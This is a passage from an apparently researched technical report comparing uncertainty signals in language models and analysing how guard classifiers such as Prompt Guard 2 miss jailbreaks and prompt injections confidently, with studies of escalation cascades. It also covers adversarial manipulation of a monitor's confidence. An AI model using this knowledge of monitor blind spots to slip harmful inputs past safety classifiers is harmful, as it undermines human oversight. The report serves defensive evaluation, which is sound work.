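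Both signals failed in the darkest images. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of internal confidence dropped to 0.62, which is not clearly better than chance with so few images. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC of its internal confidence from 0.77 to 0.54. (Ferdous could hardly get SmolVLM to state a confidence at all.)

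*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison and found a smaller advantage for token probabilities over stated confidence. Each of four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options. One confidence measure came from the probabilities of the four option numbers, after temperature scaling. For the other, the model saw its answer again and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

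| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

None of these models is small, so the results show that stated confidence can be nearly useless in large models too, at least on hard questions (GPT-4o got 63.7% right). We can't tell from these results how big the gap would be in a typical first-tier model.

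Token probabilities also become less useful as questions get harder. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence was worse in both, at 0.71 and 0.54. The AUROC of token probability also fell within English, to 0.54 on the tenth of the questions that other models found hardest, so language alone does not explain the drop. More than half of the gap between English and the African languages remained when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English. However, the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the questions may have been harder for them there.

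To keep its error rate in the African languages as low as in English, a model in a cascade could answer only 7.6% of the questions itself and would have to escalate the rest. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have kept 50.8%. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 43 points to about 5 but barely changed the share of questions the model could keep, as Shen's proof about such corrections implies.

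Translation is the main exception to the advantage of token probabilities. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, studied translations from English into five languages by two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers asked each model in five ways which words it was unsure of, and compared the replies with token probability and entropy. Stated confidence found errors better than both token probability and entropy in five of the ten combinations of model and language. Neither measure clearly beat every form of stated confidence in any combination, although entropy was the best calibrated.

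All the methods were weak, with F1 scores of at most 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the comparison favored stated confidence by testing five versions of it against two internal measures. Still, token probabilities do badly here for a good reason. A model that hesitates between "big" and "large" splits its probability between two correct words, so each looks doubtful. This problem affects a first tier that writes a free-form assessment, but not one that must write "safe" or "unsafe".

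*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that changing how the two signals are compared can change which one looks better, even for the same answers.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In a self-check, the model gets the question and its own answer and has to reply "True" or "False". Its confidence, P(True), is the probability of "True", computed from the logits of the two words just as *p* is computed from the logits of "safe" and "unsafe".

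The written verdict alone is much less useful than the probability because models tend to approve their own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. A cascade that escalated only the answers Gemma rejected would miss about two thirds of the errors. An operator who uses the probability can set a stricter threshold for accepting answers.

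Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether the second run is worth its cost. The study used five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and the same two tests as Shen, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Phalod computed the probability of each option's full text in two ways, from the average log-probability per token and from the total, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Both scores come from a single run. The self-check then judged the answer chosen by the average. These are the AUROCs:

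| Model | ARC, average | ARC, total | ARC, self-check | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, total | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
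| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, the self-check was the best signal for three of the five models. With a 10% limit on errors, Qwen-7B could keep 46.3% of its answers using the self-check, 33.4% using the total and 0.9% using the average. The scoring method may explain part of the self-check's success. Qwen-7B got 60.2% of the science questions right when its answers were chosen by the average, whereas Shen's Qwen2.5-7B got 87.9% right by writing the letter of its answer. Some of Qwen-7B's errors therefore probably didn't come from gaps in its knowledge, and a self-check should find such errors easily. A first-tier model that just picks a label would make fewer of them.

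On TruthfulQA, the total beat the self-check for every model and didn't need a second run. TinyLlama's self-check was well below chance. Its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones, so escalating the answers with low scores would have been worse than escalating at random. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch a slip in reasoning but miss a falsehood that is plausible to the model, while warning that the two tests differ in other ways. If this suggestion is correct, a self-check will help least when the first tier has misunderstood what an input is for.

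The wording and language of a self-check can also affect its results. Rewording the self-check raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. The average AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.69 on exam questions to 0.82 on trivia. This is far better than Shen found for stated confidence in models of similar size, though the tests were different. Calibration was poor, with an ECE of 27 to 37 points. The language of the self-check instruction changed the average AUROC by at most 0.02, but it could change P(True) for a single answer much more. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

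### Agreement between repeated samples

An operator who sees only text can still run the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its word choice, and measure how often it gives the same answer. The share of answers that match the most common one is called self-consistency.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested self-consistency on six models in two languages, with 20 samples per question. Self-consistency predicted the models' failures with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. In the eight combinations for which the study also trained probes, P(True) did about as well, at 0.72 to 0.84, while stated confidence reached only 0.50 to 0.59.

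Meyer and colleagues found the opposite in the two much stronger models whose stated confidence predicted errors so well. Agreement between a model's answer and three further samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, well below the AUROC of their stated confidence. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, every sample repeated the wrong answer, so checking for agreement couldn't expose the mistake. Combining agreement with stated confidence didn't reliably help either.

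Results were less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True) for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 very hard science questions. Self-consistency correlated most strongly with correctness, but stated confidence gave the best trade-off between risk and coverage, and the sample was too small to rank the methods reliably. The study concludes that none of the three is reliable enough to use alone.

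For a first tier that replies with a single label, sampling is mostly an expensive way to estimate the token probability. Suppose the harm probability is 0.02 and the operator wants to escalate everything above 0.01. The chance that ten samples contain even one "unsafe" is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

so this input would usually look unanimously safe. Telling 0.02 from 0.01 reliably would take hundreds of samples or more. Sampling has more to offer when the model reasons before it answers, because different samples may then reach different conclusions.

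### Probes on internal activations

A linear probe skips the model's output and reads its activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form for predicting whether an answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer of the model, σ is the function that converts log-odds to a probability, and training on labelled answers sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Anthropic's first tier uses the same kind of classifier, trained to detect harm rather than errors.

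Probes often find information that stated confidence lacks. Cacioli reports that probes on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Their advantage over the model's token probabilities or samples is less clear. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72, mostly below self-consistency and P(True). *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a simple predictor based on entropy. With 135 groups of problems, that difference could easily be due to chance.

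A probe that detects a problem in the input may still fail to predict the model's mistakes. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors and trained probes to detect them. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B detected the errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985. But its AUROC for predicting whether an error would turn a right answer into a wrong one was 0.49, about what chance would give.

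Probes also depend on their training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes could partly separate right from wrong long-form answers when their training data came from the same source as the test data, but this ability largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. New probes trained on the new task still worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different form from the one the old probe was trained to detect. An operator can fix this by retraining the probe on fresh labelled examples, but only after noticing that the inputs have changed.

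### Why a model may not state what its activations contain

A model produces token probabilities in the course of choosing an answer, but it has to learn to state its confidence as a separate answer. Ferdous suggests that small models learn a stock reply instead, since Qwen2-VL gave its confidence as 0.90 almost every time.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applied two probes to the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. One predicted the model's actual accuracy and explained 55% of the variation. The other predicted the confidence the model would state and explained 85%. The probes relied on directions at right angles to each other, so activations can shift along the accuracy direction without changing the stated confidence. This would explain how a model can encode that a question is difficult and still write "95%". It also fits with Cacioli's finding that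 training can greatly improve a small model's confidence reports.

A model's activations may not always contain much more information about correctness than its outputs do. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before it answered accounted for both its stated and token-based confidence. But a probe trained on the activations to predict whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from token probabilities in the same analysis. In this case, reading the activations would not have improved decisions about when to escalate.

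### What an operator can read

An operator who runs the first tier on its own machines can use any of these signals. Token probability is the obvious one to start with because it takes almost no extra computation and usually ranks errors better than the model's stated confidence. A self-check needs an extra run and a probe needs labelled data, so either is worth using only if it beats token probability on the operator's own task. The result of that comparison may not carry over to another model. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025), which compared ways of routing questions from small models to large ones in more than 1,500 settings, found that the distribution of uncertainty scores depended more on the small model and the method than on the data. An operator who replaces the first tier therefore has to choose the threshold again, and perhaps the signal too.

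Some rented models still provide token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface. Token probabilities are enough to calculate margins, entropy over a few labels and P(True), but not to run a probe, which needs internal activations. If the provider returns only text, the remaining options are stated confidence and repeated sampling. Stated confidence is a poor signal in most small models without special training, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of the weaker model, which is meant to save money.

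All of these comparisons used ordinary, difficult or degraded inputs, and none used inputs chosen to deceive the model. Darkness and blur damage an image regardless of how the model responds, but an attacker can try many versions of a request and keep the one that gets through. Low harm scores would then be far more common among the errors that reach the operator than among ordinary errors, so we can't infer from an AUROC of 0.9 on food photographs or exam questions how well token probabilities would identify those errors.

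## How confident safety classifiers are when they miss an attack

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce something its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. A prompt injection is text, often from a third party, that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user never gave it. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small, free classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, designed to detect both. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, Meta trained them on a large corpus of known attacks and recommends further training on data from the application they will protect.

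Researchers have gathered thousands of jailbreaks and prompt injections into public collections. Tests of how a classifier scores these attacks probably understate what a determined attacker can achieve, because the attacks weren't adapted to that classifier.

### Overconfidence in guard models

Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic study of calibration in guard models, testing nine models on 12 datasets. On one large set of prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 points on users' prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 on chatbots' responses. Every model's average was above the study's limit of 10 points.

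ECE is a poor guide to how sure a classifier is when it misses an attack, because it counts too little confidence the same as too much and mixes missed attacks with all other verdicts. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points. (F1 combines the share of attacks a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100% is perfect.) If both figures follow the usual definitions, most of that ECE came from too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. More than 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

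Recalibration helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on one dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered average ECE on prompts from 14.4 to 14.0 points for WildGuard and from 28.5 to 26.3 for Llama-Guard. Another correction measures a model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank input and adjusts for it. WildGuard, for example, gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. This correction improved most models' calibration on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1.

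Newer guard models still miss many attacks. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three of them on 13 datasets. On average, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of harmful inputs, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B missed 49% and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 59%, while they flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

Some models may score higher on public test prompts because they have seen them before. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and it may favor attacks that Young expected to work.

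The new set also contains only 10 harmless prompts, while more than a third of the public prompts are harmless. This difference explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop from 51.1% to 24.8%. Judging by Young's totals, it blocked roughly one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, though, because it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

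Larger models were not always more accurate. LlamaGuard-3's 1-billion-parameter version classified 59.9% of all prompts correctly, while its 8-billion-parameter version classified 48.4% correctly. Young did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from these results whether the classifiers were unsure about the attacks they missed.

### The scores of 39,119 missed attacks

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured this directly for prompt injection. They compared the two Prompt Guard models, GPT-5.5 (which had to state an attack probability) and Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe trained to give calibrated probabilities for decisions. They chose all prompts, temperatures and thresholds on separate data before the main test.

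The test set had 47,611 inputs, of which 41,981 (88.2%) were attacks. Most of the attacks (36,075) came from BIPIA, a collection of injections placed in outside content such as documents. In the table, an attack counts as missed if the classifier assigns it an attack probability below 0.5. AUROC measures how well the scores rank attacks above harmless inputs.

| System | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Average attack probability of missed attacks | Share of missed attacks that scored 0.10 or more |
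|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.0107 | At most 11% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.0171 | At most 17% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.1630 | At least 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.0591 | At most 59% |

The larger Prompt Guard missed 39,119 attacks. It gave them an average attack probability of 0.0107, which corresponds to about 99% confidence that they were harmless.

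An average doesn't show that every miss was confident. Some of the missed attacks could have scored just under 0.5, where an uncertainty rule would escalate them. But the average limits how many there can be, and the last column of the table follows from it. If a share *s* of the misses scored 0.10 or more, those misses alone contribute at least 0.10 × *s* to the average, so

$$s \le \frac{0.0107}{0.10} = 10.7\%$$

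An uncertainty band from 0.10 to 0.90 would thus have escalated at most about 4,200 of the 39,119 misses and let at least 34,900 through as confident misses. Lowering the bottom of the band to 0.05 would have raised the maximum to 21.4% of the misses. At least 15% of Jev's misses must have scored above 0.10, because they averaged 0.163 and none scored 0.5 or more. The figure for GPT-5.5 is compatible with anything from almost no uncertain misses to a majority.

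The result depends heavily on BIPIA. The larger Prompt Guard gave BIPIA inputs an average attack probability of about 0.02, but gave 526 human-written attacks from another collection, TensorTrust, an average of 0.82. Biswas (2026) also found in *Confidently Wrong* that many BIPIA items are ordinary task requests, which a detector is arguably right to let through. Lan and colleagues don't describe removing such items, so some of the 39,119 misses may not be real failures.

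### What escalation recovered, and at what cost

Temperature scaling made the scores look much less confident. After Lan and colleagues fitted a temperature on 2,000 examples, the average attack probability that the larger Prompt Guard assigned to the attacks it missed rose from 0.0107 to 0.2869, and its ECE fell from 82.1 to 57.1 points. But it still missed the same 39,119 attacks, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. A temperature of 5 turns 0.0107 into 0.288, which is still below 0.5.

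After temperature scaling, a band from 0.10 to 0.90 would escalate far more of the misses, at least 46% of them. But scaling also moves harmless inputs towards 0.5, so this isn't a real gain. At a temperature of 5, the band covers every input with an original score between about 0.00002 and 0.99998, and an operator could have chosen that range without recalibrating.

The study then tested how much full cascades had to escalate to miss no more than 1% of attacks. Each first tier escalated its most uncertain inputs first, and GPT-5.5 made the final decision on the escalated inputs.

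| First tier | Share of inputs escalated | Attacks missed by the cascade | Harmless inputs blocked by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.8% |

With the larger Prompt Guard, GPT-5.5 checked about 43,750 of the 47,611 inputs. The cascade caught at least 38,700 of the 39,119 attacks that Prompt Guard alone missed, and let 419 attacks through. It also blocked about 2,280 of the 5,630 harmless inputs. The average time per input rose from 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard alone to 3.7 seconds.

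Many of the false alarms came from the second tier. Lan and colleagues set GPT-5.5 to block anything with an attack probability above about 5%, so that it missed no attacks in a calibration sample. At that setting, it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the sample. When a reviewer blocks nearly everything, the system can easily keep missed attacks low if the first tier escalates enough inputs.

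The escalation rates also reflect the unusual mix of inputs. Attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed made up 82% of the test set, so even a perfect ranking would have had to escalate 81% of inputs to reach the 1% target. On real traffic, where attacks are rare, a perfect ranking would escalate very little, and the 91.89% figure can't be used to estimate how much Prompt Guard would need to escalate there. Jev's result is more informative because it missed far fewer attacks on its own. A perfect ranking would have had to escalate only 56% of inputs, but ranking by Jev's own uncertainty required escalating 92.55%, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to which inputs needed escalating.

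### Thresholds far below one half

A first tier that uses the suspicion rule can use a threshold below 0.5. For the two Prompt Guard models and a third detector, ProtectAI-v2, Biswas chose the thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary test collection. These were 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard, 0.021 for the smaller one and 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2. Biswas then kept these thresholds fixed and changed the type of attack.

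| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 direct attacks, from the collection used to set the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| 396 jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 60 injections in documents, with harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 150 injections in documents, without harmful content | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| *Harmless documents flagged* | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

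Biswas took the document injections from BIPIA and removed those that were ordinary task requests. About two in five of the remaining injections worked against two open language models that had no other defence, and those a detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught.

To describe how confident the misses were, Biswas defines severity, *S*, as the average probability of "harmless" across the set *M* of missed attacks:

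$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i)$$

Severity was between 0.990 and 0.999 in every case with at least ten misses, even though the share of attacks missed ranged from 8% to 97%. The thresholds guarantee most of this result, so it is not strong evidence that misses are always confident. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity cannot be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and also reports the average attack probability of the misses, which is more useful. It was roughly 0.001 to 0.007, between a half and a thirtieth of the relevant threshold, so most misses were not close calls even within the narrow range of scores below the threshold.

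The low thresholds also complicate the comparison of model sizes. The smaller Prompt Guard missed far more attacks than the larger one in every category, while severity barely changed. Biswas concludes that size affects how often a detector misses attacks but not how confident it is when it misses them. But the two thresholds forced severity above 0.979 and 0.996, so it had almost no room to change.

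The same goes for the intervals around the severity results, which are at most 0.004 wide because all the misses lie between zero and a tiny threshold. The intervals for the share of attacks missed are much wider. The larger Prompt Guard missed 13 of the 60 injections with harmful content (21.7%, with a 95% interval of 11.7% to 33.3%). All the document injections came from one collection, which adds uncertainty that the intervals don't cover.

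An ordinary calibration check would not have revealed how low the attacks' scores were. For injections with harmful content, Biswas measured the larger Prompt Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) at 6.2 points when attacks were pooled with harmless documents, but 90.7 points on the attacks alone. The 60 attacks were only 7% of the pooled inputs, so even failing completely on all of them would have added only about 7 points.

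Those 90.7 points mean that the 60 attacks had an average attack probability of 0.093. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed at least 81% of them. With the threshold at 0.004, it caught 78% but also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. Escalation can therefore recover attacks that a classifier scores as very probably harmless, provided that most harmless inputs score even lower.

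The same threshold, with the same share of harmless documents flagged, caught only 31% of the injections without harmful content. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard missed 68% of the injections with harmful content and 96% of those without it. The scores of injections without harmful content overlapped so much with those of harmless documents that any threshold low enough to catch these attacks would have flagged too many harmless documents.

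### From curated prompts to real users

A low threshold is useful only if the second tier can handle the cases it escalates, and operators often have to estimate this from test data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable such estimates are. They tested five jailbreak detectors with each of four language models, giving 20 combinations. Four of the detectors read the model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unpredictable the text is.

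The threshold for each combination was set to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At the same thresholds, the detectors flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, in 19 of the 20 combinations. One of the 19 flagged only 5.2%, but a linear probe, the type of classifier in Anthropic's first tier, flagged 15% to 26% depending on the language model. On ToxicChat, another set of real prompts, a detector named MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%.

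With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. The small sample wasn't the main problem, since MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when they set it on Dolly. In a cascade, the Dolly thresholds would often have sent the second tier two to five times the expected volume of harmless traffic.

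Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms close to the budget but greatly reduced detection. The linear probe's detection rate, averaged over 12 families of jailbreak, fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of its apparent success had come from flagging more harmless prompts than the budget allowed. With a false-alarm budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

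Averages also hid near-total failures on single families of jailbreaks. On one language model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but caught only 0.2% of it. On another, it caught 11.4% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. Nearly all of these attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have caught them, but an operator would have had to test on that family to know this.

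### Whether better calibration improves escalation

A classifier with better calibrated scores on attacks isn't necessarily better at choosing what to escalate, because a classifier can be well calibrated and still rank inputs poorly. Biswas's injections without harmful content are a good test. A perfectly calibrated classifier that recognised every attack would give these injections an average attack probability of 1. Besides the three detectors, Biswas ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, as a judge and computed its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

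| Classifier | Average attack probability | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.150 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.003 | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.005 | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.008 | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

ProtectAI-v2 had the least badly calibrated scores on these attacks, but it ranked them worse than chance because harmless documents tended to score higher. The judge's scores were almost as wrong as they could be, and its misses had a severity of 1.000, but it was by far the best at ranking attacks above harmless documents. It missed 80.5% of the attacks because the frozen threshold was too high for this kind of input, and an operator could catch more of them by lowering the threshold.

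Biswas predicts that escalating low-confidence inputs will not recover confident misses, but does not test this. The prediction is right for any rule whose escalation threshold is above the scores of the missed attacks. The threshold could be lowered for the judge, but lowering it for ProtectAI-v2 would escalate harmless documents faster than attacks.

Lan and colleagues' cascades gave a similar result. Jev gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 0.163, about 15 times as high as the larger Prompt Guard did for its own misses, but Jev needed just as much escalation to reach the 1% target.

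Faulkner and colleagues found a similar split in models they had trained to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right. When tested on datasets left out of their training, these predictors never had an average ECE below 20.6 points, though the best reached an error-detection AUROC of 0.781. For Qwen3Guard's verdicts, a small network had a worse ECE than a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model (27.6 points against 23.7) but ranked the verdicts better (AUROC of 0.688 against 0.647). Even with the best rankings, a cascade could have accepted only 37.5% to 52.0% of the guard models' verdicts while keeping the error rate at 15%.

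*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether recalibration improves escalation from a small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, to a larger one, Llama-Guard-3-8B. An escalation counted as useful only if the small model was wrong and the large one right. The baseline rule escalated an input when the small model's entropy exceeded 0.5 bits, which means a confidence below about 89%. Averaged over six datasets, its F1 score for identifying useful escalations was 0.346. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.259, and two other corrections lowered it to 0.311.

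Temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence, so the most likely explanation is that more inputs that did not need the larger model crossed the fixed cut-off. Moving the cut-off would have undone the effect.

Calibrating the small model's confidence can't show whether the larger model would correct its mistakes. With perfect calibration, three in ten verdicts given at 70% confidence would be wrong, but the larger model might get those wrong too. On one test set, the small model failed and the large one succeeded on only 5.27% of inputs. If a cascade escalated only those inputs, its F1 for detecting harm would be 0.815, compared with 0.670 for the small model alone and 0.709 for the large model on every input. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the small model's activations to find these cases. Its F1 for finding them was 0.505, better than the entropy rule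 but far from perfect.

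## Whether confidence can be manipulated on purpose

Lan et al. and Biswas tested classifiers on attacks from public collections, which were not tailored to those classifiers. An adaptive attacker changes inputs in response to how the defence behaves. Against a cascade, such an attacker could try to lower the first tier's confidence so that it escalates more inputs, raise its confidence so that it escalates fewer, or change its verdict without changing its confidence.

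These invented scores show what each aim means, again with an uncertainty band from 0.10 to 0.90 and a suspicion threshold of 0.10:

| Attacker's aim | Harm probability *p* | Confidence in the verdict | Uncertainty rule | Suspicion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.98 → 0.60 | Passes → escalated | Passes → escalated |
| Raise confidence | 0.30 → 0.02 | 0.70 → 0.98 | Escalated → passes | Escalated → passes |
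| Change the verdict | 0.97 → 0.03 | 0.97 → 0.97 | Blocked → passes | Escalated → passes |

Raising confidence helps an attacker only when the first tier already leans towards "harmless". At *p* = 0.70, it would make the first tier more confident in "harmful", and the uncertainty rule would end up blocking the input. When the score comes from token probabilities, raising confidence in a "harmless" verdict and overturning a "harmful" one are the same attack, since both push *p* towards zero. With stated confidence, the verdict and the number are separate pieces of text, so a manipulated input can change one without changing the other.

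### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far deliberate changes to an input can move a model's stated confidence. Their main models were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from TruthfulQA, from a set of medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models gave their confidence in one of four ways:

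- directly after the answer;
- after reasoning step by step;
- separately for each step of the reasoning, with the researchers combining the numbers;
- in three sampled replies, with the researchers averaging the numbers.

The researchers searched for changes to the wording that lowered confidence but kept roughly the same meaning. They tried four kinds of change on 200 questions from each set. One kind lowered average confidence by 5.8 percentage points across all models, question sets and methods, and another by 7.6. Confidence did not fall on most questions, but where it did, it fell by about 18 points on average. On the two larger models, the average fall was between 4 and 7 points.

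When GPT-3.5 rated each step separately on StrategyQA, attacks lowered its confidence by about 30 points, from 85.6% to roughly 55%, which was the largest drop. This method generally produced the lowest confidence even before any attack, and attacks lowered it most easily. Obadinma and Zhu also tested short texts that an attacker could add to the model's instructions and reuse for many questions. The most effective one lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points in one setting, but the average drop over all settings was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5.

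Answers changed much more readily than confidence did. On the medical questions, one kind of change lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence only from 93.9% to 92.1%, but changed 62.2% of the answers that had been right. A threshold on stated confidence would have caught few of the changed answers, because confidence fell on only 18.5% of the questions.

The study's most striking result, a setting in which every right answer changed, is much weaker evidence. It comes from Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA. The published percentages imply that the model answered only 7 of the 200 original questions correctly, when guessing would have got about 50. Many of its replies were probably unreadable, since the researchers counted a reply without a recognisable answer as "none of the above". The 29.5-point fall comes from the same model, method and question set, where a missing confidence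 score counted as 25%, so part of the fall may reflect malformed replies.

The search also stopped as soon as an answer changed, which may have kept confidence from falling further. In a variant that had to leave the answer unchanged, confidence fell by an average of 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-3.5.

All these attacks lowered confidence, which would make a monitor escalate more often. They are evidence that stated confidence is unstable, but only indirect evidence that an attacker can make the first tier pass a harmful input with high confidence.

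### Errors that keep their confidence

A side test in the same study is closer to that danger. It used film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether a review was positive or negative. The alterations were not designed to affect confidence. GPT-3.5 judged all the original reviews correctly but only about 86% of the altered ones. Its average stated confidence fell by just 2.3 to 4.7 points, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

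An average can hide a larger fall on the errors themselves. With the simplest prompt, 13.7% of the answers became wrong and average confidence fell by 2.3 points. If the whole fall came from the wrong answers, their confidence fell by

$$\frac{2.3}{0.137} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

on average. A high escalation threshold might then catch many of them. If the fall was spread evenly over right and wrong answers, a threshold would be almost useless. The published averages fit both possibilities.

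Another test suggests that stated confidence depends surprisingly little on the question. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted more words from the questions, in order of importance, the models changed their answers more often. But average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting level even when most of the question was gone.

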